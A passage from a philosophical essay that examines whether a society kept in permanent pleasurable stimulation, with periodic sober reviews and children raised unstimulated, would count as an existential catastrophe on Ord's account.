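The founders could try to meet these objections with a binding review, such as the sober year in every fifty. As long as the reviews worked, the society would keep its potential, so on Ord's account the stimulation would not yet be an existential catastrophe. Even a 10,000-year delay would take up only 0.001 per cent of a future that lasted a billion years.

The reviews would matter only if the society could still leave. If nobody could farm or practise medicine any more, leaving would be disastrous, and people would reasonably vote to stay. Reviewers might also spend most of the year craving stimulation, which would keep them from being the calm judges that the dentist example calls for. Those who had never lived any other way might need much longer than a year to learn what they were giving up.

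Every review would also give people a chance to abolish the reviews. If there were a one-in-twenty chance of that each time, there would be an even chance that the reviews would end within about 14 rounds, or 700 years. They would then only have postponed the permanent choice. The founders could forbid abolition and have the caretaker enforce the rule. That would also bind later generations without their consent, but it would leave them free to choose everything else, and they would probably forgive it much more easily than a rule that kept them plugged in.

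Besides having a review, children would have to grow up without stimulation and decide as adults for their consent to mean as much as a founder's. If they decided at 25 and everyone lived to 80, about 31 per cent of a stable population would be under 25 and living ordinary lives, as would the parents, teachers and friends bringing them up. That society would answer the objection about consent much better than one that stimulated people from birth, but too many of its people would be pursuing other things for it to count as civilizational wireheading.
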